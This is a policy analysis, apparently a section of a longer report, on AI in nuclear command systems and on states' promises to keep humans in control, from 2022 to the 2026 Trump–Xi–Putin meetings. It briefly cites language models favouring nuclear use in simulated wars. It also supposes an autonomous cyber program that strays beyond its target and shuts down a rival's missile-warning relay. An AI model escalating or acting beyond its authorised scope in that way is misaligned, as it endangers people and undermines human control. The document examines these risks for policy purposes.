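"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He adds that language models are already advising human strategists.

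### What nuclear-armed states are known to use

All five states in Saltini's study have AI in their nuclear command systems, if the term includes the fixed-rule software of the Cold War. Much less is known about their use of trained models. Saltini collected statements from officials and outside experts on each country, and almost all of the statements describe what AI could be good for, not what anyone has installed.

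The table separates reported use from ambitions and inferences and leaves out fixed-rule software. It draws on Saltini for the five recognised powers, on Su and colleagues for India, Pakistan and China's sensors, and on a 2026 assessment by the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp for American work. Almost nothing is public about Israel and North Korea.

| State | Reported use or work | Ambition or inference |
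|---|---|---|
| United States | AI to protect nuclear command from cyberattack | Officials want better warning, attack assessment and decision support |
| Russia | Experts describe AI that guards sites and patrol routes and supports daily decisions | Experts see uses in planning retaliation and perhaps in semi-automatic transmission of launch orders |
| China | New warning radars and satellites, with no confirmed role for AI | Officials want better early warning and more AI in military command |
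| France | No confirmed nuclear use | Officials see uses in early warning and in comparing courses of action |
| United Kingdom | No confirmed nuclear use | Officials see uses in combining data and planning, without linking them to nuclear weapons |
| India | AI-based guidance in BrahMos cruise missiles, used with conventional warheads | Talks with Russia about long-range warning radars, with no confirmed role for AI |
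| Pakistan | No confirmed nuclear use | Short warning times create an incentive for faster assessment |

A lack of confirmed use is weak evidence either way. French officials avoid discussing AI in nuclear forces partly because they consider the technology immature and partly because France has a conservative tradition of debate about deterrence. Chinese analysts also call the technology too immature for nuclear decisions. But Yang Chengjun, a retired colonel of China's missile forces, has claimed that China can react to an attack "within a few minutes" and retaliate before the enemy's weapons land. Faster data processing would clearly help a state with that aim, though Su and colleagues note that nobody has yet directly linked AI to such efforts.

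Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it had used AI for intelligence and planning in Iran.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because intelligence analysis also informs nuclear decisions. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, an American program that combines data and helps identify targets. With Maven, 20 people in an army corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. In the war against Iran, it reportedly took minutes to give senior commanders information that used to take hours or days. Officers who rely on such a system in a conventional war will probably keep relying on it if the war threatens to turn nuclear, even if nobody approved it for nuclear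 use.

### When better analysis helps

A leader could still benefit from AI. Saltini writes that both superpowers automated early warning during the Cold War partly to give officials more time to deliberate. Trained software could do more by combining far more data than officers can read, telling different kinds of attack apart, and working when people are tired.

Suppose a president must decide within 20 minutes of a launch and officers need 8 minutes to assess the warning. That leaves 12 minutes to decide. Software that cut the assessment to 3 minutes would leave 17. But the president might not keep the extra 5 minutes, because the government might use them to launch sooner or a rival might cancel them out by deploying faster missiles.

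People also make fatal mistakes by ignoring machines. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. A ban on using advanced software to assess threats would have risks too.

The benefits of AI advice are most convincing for detecting missiles, where engineers can at least test a program on real rocket launches and harmless events. They can't do the same for a program that ranks nuclear options, because nobody knows how any of the options would have turned out. Using AI to predict an attack days ahead is also doubtful. If the attack never comes, the program's designers can't easily tell whether the prediction was wrong or the rival changed its mind. A leader who believes the prediction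 could also be tempted to strike first.

It also matters whether the software adds a check or replaces one. Participants in Saltini's exercises wanted separate warning systems that did not all rely on the same AI and data. If a command installs a program to compare satellite and radar data but removes the officers who used to do this, it may end up with no more protection than before. Commands have a financial incentive to remove them, since cutting staff is one of the reasons for buying the program.

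### Disturbing a rival's nuclear command

AI can also bring nuclear war closer without being part of any state's nuclear command, even if states keep their promises to leave nuclear decisions to humans. Suppose a state uses an autonomous program to disable a rival's air defences. The program follows a network connection to a relay that also carries missile warnings, and shuts down the relay. The rival's officers lose part of their warning data in the middle of a war, and can't tell whether this is an accident or the start of a decapitating strike. The danger would be obvious if the rival were Russia, whose doctrine, Saltini explains, treats an attack on its nuclear command as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons.

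Conventional weapons can have the same effect. The BrahMos missile that struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres in May 2025 belonged to a type with AI-based guidance and target recognition. There is no sign that software chose the target or that the missile went astray, so this was not a loss of control. But the strike shows how close an ordinary military target can be to a nuclear command centre, and a weapon that chose its own targets might not distinguish between them.

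A state may also react to the possibility that AI might help an enemy find its nuclear forces. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Su and colleagues cite, warned that AI and better sensors could expose American missile submarines, and recommended mobile land-based missiles to compensate. Researchers at Tsinghua University have described Chinese and Russian fears that the United States will learn to track their mobile launchers. These concerns don't show that anyone can find the submarines now. But the best argument against an American dead hand was that submarines at sea would survive an attack on Washington. If governments stop believing this, they will see more benefit in automatic retaliation, even if the submarines are still safe.

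Self-interest gives only partial protection. A state has good reason to keep its own programs from accidentally entering a rival's nuclear command, since the rival might respond with nuclear weapons. But it may also want to be able to attack that command deliberately, and it could use much of the same technology to do so. Saltini reports China's position that nuclear-armed states should not use AI-enabled systems to strike each other's strategic assets at all. That would rule out deliberate attacks as well as accidents, so a state that plans for such attacks is unlikely to agree. Su and colleagues also expect AI to give states without nuclear weapons new ways to disrupt a stronger enemy's forces, and an agreement among nuclear-armed states would not cover them.

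## What nuclear-armed states have promised and done

Since 2022, most of the recognised nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of the use of nuclear weapons. None of these promises is a treaty. Some cover only the decision to use the weapons, while others also cover the warnings and advice that leaders rely on, which is where armed forces want to use AI.

### Promises from 2022 to 2024

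At a 2022 meeting to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised human "control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. France repeated the promise to the UN on behalf of all three in its *Explanation of vote* (2025).

The word "informing" means this promise covers much more than the launch order, since warning officers and intelligence analysts inform the decision. But the promise applies only to "critical" actions, and each government judges for itself which actions are critical. "Involvement" could mean as little as a person watching a screen. The promise is also only political, so a government that broke it would not have broken any law, though it might be embarrassed if anyone found out.

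In September 2024, South Korea hosted a summit on the responsible military use of AI. About 60 states endorsed its non-binding "blueprint for action", which used nearly the same words about nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse the blueprint, although it had supported the declaration from the first summit in the series a year earlier.

Two months later, China accepted a narrower commitment. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that the two leaders, meeting in Lima, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers the decision but not the actions that inform it or carry it out. A warning system that ran without people would break the 2022 promise but arguably not the Lima statement, as long as a person made the final choice.

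China may have rejected the Seoul blueprint because it covered decision support, but China could have had other reasons for staying out. The blueprint dealt with military AI in general, and American allies had led the process that produced it.

The United States had meanwhile written a rule for its own agencies. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) describes an October 2024 framework that prohibits agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions "to initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment". Agencies could seek waivers from some of the framework's other requirements, but not from its prohibitions. The rule is more precise than the promise to other countries and also covers the decision to stop using nuclear weapons. But it came from the executive branch, so a later president could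 replace it without asking Congress.

The framework accompanied a memorandum meant to speed up the military use of AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said when introducing the memorandum that the United States had to deploy AI for national security faster than its rivals. The administration evidently saw no conflict between that aim and a ban on removing people from nuclear decisions.

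In section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out the president's nuclear decisions requires deliberate human action. This statement of policy has the authority of a statute but is weaker than a prohibition. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by denying federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Section 1638 also focuses on how the military carries out the president's decision, so it is less clear what it requires of software that advises the president.

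### The General Assembly's demand

States without nuclear weapons then tried to turn these promises into a general rule. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which Mexico had proposed. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, whether or not those systems include AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to explain how they put those policies into practice, but only voluntarily and without prejudice to national security. It puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year.

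A resolution like this does not bind anyone, despite the strong word "demands". It is also unclear which states the request for published policies covers. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, "nuclear-weapon states" means only the five recognised powers. If the resolution uses the term the same way, the request does not cover India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

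France, Britain and the United States objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and in the same statement repeated their promise of human control. The resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as checking that states have given up weapons. The three governments presumably meant better warning and analysis for their own forces, since nobody has argued at the UN for the benefits of automatic launch. Their objection suggests that they did not want to rule out using AI for decision support, which need not conflict with their promise.

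The American vote may also have had little to do with nuclear weapons. On the same day, the Assembly passed a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the United States voted against this resolution after supporting a similar one in 2024. The United States explained the change by saying it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". A government with that policy might well have opposed resolution 80/23 even if it agreed with its provisions on human control.

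The United States was also impatient with declarations in general. Its *Explanation of vote* (2025) on nuclear resolutions argued that the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". It blamed China for expanding its arsenal and Russia for developing new kinds of nuclear weapon.

*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) summarises the reasons other states gave. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly did. China abstained, but its reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out AI risks beyond nuclear command systems and ignored differences in how states manage those systems and what they disclose about them.

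Pakistan's first complaint is a reason to want a wider text, because a ban on AI in nuclear command would do nothing about a weapon like the Indian missile that struck near Pakistan's command centres in May 2025. Its other complaint is a reason to want a narrower one, since a state that discloses little about its nuclear command would find it awkward to publish a policy and report on it.

### Russia and the states outside the treaty

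Of the five recognised nuclear powers, only Russia has not endorsed human control of nuclear decisions in the texts described above. At the UN, Russia objected to the forum, which doesn't show that it wants a machine to be able to launch its missiles. But Russia still has Perimeter, and a clear promise of human control would lead others to ask what Perimeter's crew does, a question Russia has reason to avoid.

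Pravda.Ru, citing the Arms Control Association, reports that the five recognised powers are holding closed consultations on AI and strategic stability as part of the treaty's review process. That would suit Russia, which wanted the nuclear states to talk first. But Pravda.Ru is a weak source, and it wrongly describes resolution 80/23 as prohibiting AI from starting a nuclear strike. Even if the consultations are taking place, outsiders cannot compare what the five governments say there with what they do.

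India's abstention is hard to interpret without its reasons. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), which gives an Indian policy institute's view and not the government's, calls the resolution a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and by uneven commitments between states. India's rule that only a political council can authorise nuclear use implies that a computer cannot, but it does not settle how much of the council's information may come from a computer.

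Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly publish a policy on how it commands them. It would probably have voted the same way whatever it thought of AI. North Korea's vote is more worrying, because accepting the resolution would have meant explaining whether people or machines would carry out the "automatic" retaliation in its law.

### The meetings in Shenzhen

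The United States and China returned to the subject in the autumn of 2026, this time as part of a wider discussion of AI. Trump and Xi agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents, but it still lacked details two months later, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, which expected them within days. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* names Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, as the officials behind the dialogue. Neither man commands any weapons, which may not matter for a cyberattack by a stray commercial program, but a warning about a missile would need to reach the armed forces in minutes.

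Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes another version, in which no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved".

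These rules differ in scope. A rule for "any" military decision would cover a drone choosing a target, while a rule for "major" operations might require only that a general approve the campaign in which the drone takes part. All the versions ask for human involvement, which is weaker than the human control that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima because, taken literally, it lets the machine make the decision as long as a person has some part in it. Bessent was speaking in a television interview, so his wording shouldn't be read too closely, but it is the only text available.

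He also did not mention nuclear weapons in connection with the rule. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that he described a separate discussion about "containing the growth of nuclear weapons". His rule would cover a nuclear launch by implication, because a launch is a major military action, but the Lima statement is more explicit.

China's account is vaguer. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report attributes this to Xi alone, describes no agreement, and doesn't mention military decisions or nuclear use in connection with AI. The phrase had already appeared in September in the title of Stan's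 *‘Always under human control’* (2026), which reported Xi's approach to Trump on an AI dialogue.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement Bessent described. Trump's own remarks did not settle the matter. Frudd (2026) reports in The Epoch Times that Trump announced "joint guardrails" for AI and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The White House did not answer the newspaper's request for more detail before publication. On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

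China has not confirmed the rule, so it rests on Bessent's account of a conversation. That account deserves some weight because Bessent went to Asia with Trump and leads US relations with China. Xi may have agreed to a military rule in private and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into something more specific. The second explanation fits Trump's vague description slightly better, but there is too little evidence to choose between them.

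### The declaration with Putin

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi later that day for the first summit of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. Pravda.Ru had relayed a report in the South China Morning Post that the three countries were seeking an agreement on human control of nuclear decisions. They published no such agreement that day.

Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has four points and does not mention AI. The last point reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and says the three countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The other points cover UN reform, fuel supplies and the legal immunity of state officials. Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026) reports that all three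 governments published similar versions, which differed mainly in the order of the countries' names. The governments agreed on what to publish, unlike after the Trump–Xi meeting.

AI could come up in the promised dialogue, but the declaration sets no date for that dialogue. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that the leaders announced no arms control talks. According to the article, Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

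Reagan said in 1984 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and the United States and the Soviet Union jointly adopted the sentence the next year. The leaders of all five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022. Less than two months later, Putin invaded Ukraine and publicly ordered his nuclear forces onto a higher state of readiness. The sentence has been easy to repeat partly because it doesn't forbid either step.

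The next occasion was to be the G20 summit in Florida on 14–15 December. On 5 December, Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported that Trump had said Xi would attend. A Romanian report, *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026), said that Trump had stated a day earlier that Putin probably would not, though Russia would send a senior official. The main subjects planned for the summit were deregulation, energy security and new technologies, and did not include nuclear command.

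The table lists the texts that deal with AI or human control. The declaration with Putin doesn't qualify.

| Text | What people are to control | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French promise, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Political promise |
| US framework, October 2024 | The same, for the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use | Instruction to US agencies, which a president can change |
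| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | Human action in carrying out the president's decisions, among other safeguards | Statement of policy in US law |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | The whole nuclear command system | Recommendation, despite the word "demands" |
| Trump and Xi in Bessent's account, November 2026 | Human involvement in "major" military operations, or in any military decision | None, and no published text |

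### Real interest or cheap talk

Bessent denied that the understanding with China had anything to do with the race for better AI. In the same interview, he said that the United States had to stay ahead and that American laboratories were the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips. If he was right about what the presidents agreed, the two governments shared an interest that neither wanted to bargain over, despite their bitter contest.

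Sullivan's comment on the Lima statement supports a more sceptical view, that Biden and Xi gave up something neither was planning to do. He said that neither side had been about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI. The American promise of 2022 began similarly, with Pentagon officials who couldn't see why anyone would want AI to have that control.

Bessent's remark supports the sceptics too, since an agreement that has nothing to do with competition leaves both sides free to compete. Sullivan's comment is what one would expect if the shared interest were real. In the payoff model used earlier, restraint is self-enforcing when the machine's benefit *b* is smaller than its accident risk *c*. A state in that position already has good reasons not to want the machine, so its promise not to build one may well be sincere even though it gives up nothing.

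A promise that requires no sacrifice doesn't show how a state would behave if *b* rose above *c*. A government would sign the Lima statement whether its commitment was durable, meaning it would keep it even at some disadvantage, or merely convenient, meaning it would drop it as soon as the machine became attractive.

Signing a statement like Lima's is weak evidence that a government's commitment is durable and not just convenient. To use invented numbers, if an observer thinks the two equally likely, and governments with durable commitments would sign 95 per cent of the time and those with convenient ones 90 per cent of the time, a signature should raise the observer's estimate that the commitment is durable from 50 to only 51 per cent. Publishing strict limits on its own warning software would be stronger evidence. If 30 per cent of governments with durable commitments would do so, but only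 5 per cent of those with convenient ones, publication should raise the estimate from 50 to 86 per cent. Not publishing should lower it only to 42 per cent, since most governments with durable commitments would not publish such limits either.

### What the record adds

The Biden administration made the American promise in 2022, and the Trump administration repeated it at the UN in October 2025. This continuity is some evidence of commitment, because the Trump administration readily dropped other Biden positions and was by then opposing a resolution on military AI much like one the United States had supported the year before. However, the promise was easy to keep, and repeating it required no concessions.

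China's behaviour in 2024 shows that governments pay attention to the wording of such texts. If China had thought them meaningless, it could have endorsed the Seoul blueprint and ignored it. Its refusal suggests that it expected endorsement to cause some inconvenience, perhaps awkward questions from other states. But this makes the promises it did accept less impressive, because a government that avoids inconvenient texts will mostly sign ones that don't constrain it.

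The vote on resolution 80/23 looks like a better test, since the resolution called on governments to publish a policy and describe how it works, which would take some effort and might expose them to criticism. None of the nuclear-armed states supported it. But a government that does not want the freedom to automate a launch could still object to the UN's role, to the broad demand for oversight of every command system, or to the preamble's call for the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

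The sceptics can also point to nuclear policy more generally. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, and China still rejects three-way talks on reductions. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the leaders' sentence on nuclear war "positive" but said that "much more than rhetoric" was needed. These governments find it hard to agree on restraints that require them to give something up. However, warheads are a poor comparison with machines that can launch them, because each government believes its warheads protect it, while a machine that might fire them by mistake would endanger its owner.

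The US and Chinese armed forces are both moving towards more automation in conventional war. On 30 September 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation in Washington, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. These developments do not break any promise about nuclear launch, but they make it more likely that the person who makes the final decision will receive information that software has already sorted and judged.

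### Conduct that would count as evidence

Limits on decision support would be the most informative evidence of whether states mean their promises, because many of these tools are useful and states would lose something by giving them up. The United States, Britain and France have already promised human control over actions that are critical to informing a decision. They could publish a list of those actions without revealing any software. They could also require that the officers who judge a warning see the sensor data as well as a model's score, and that at least one source of warning never passes through the model. Such rules would require more time and staff. If a command kept paying for the extra officers after the software had worked well for ten years, that would be good evidence that it meant its promise.

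A government might rationally want AI to sort radar data but never let it order a launch. Britain, France and the United States took roughly this position at the UN, so critics are mistaken to treat their vote as evidence that they want automated launch.

Another test is whether a government would give up launch on warning, accepting the possible loss of its silo-based missiles to avoid responding to a false alarm. This would be a modest sacrifice for the United States, because its submarines would survive, so even a government that restrained itself only when convenient might make it. The same step would be stronger evidence from a state that kept most of its warheads on land. China seems to be moving toward launch on warning, judging by its new warning satellites and radars.

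Governments could also make their promises harder to break. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgement as the US military adopts AI. Congress had not passed them when Frudd wrote about them in November. A law that denied money to any automated launch system would restrain a president more than section 1638 does, because a president who secretly built one would be breaking the law as well as a promise. China has no independent legislature to restrain Xi in this way, so a promise to a foreign government may be the most it can offer.

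The best evidence would come from a state that had begun to doubt it could retaliate after a nuclear attack and still kept a person in charge of the launch. The Soviet Union came close to this in the 1980s, when it built Perimeter and apparently rejected a version without a crew. As far as the public record shows, none of the promises made since 2022 has been tested under that kind of fear. If an American president learned that a rival could track the country's submarines, the decision on the next budget request for automated retaliation would be better evidence than another summit statement.
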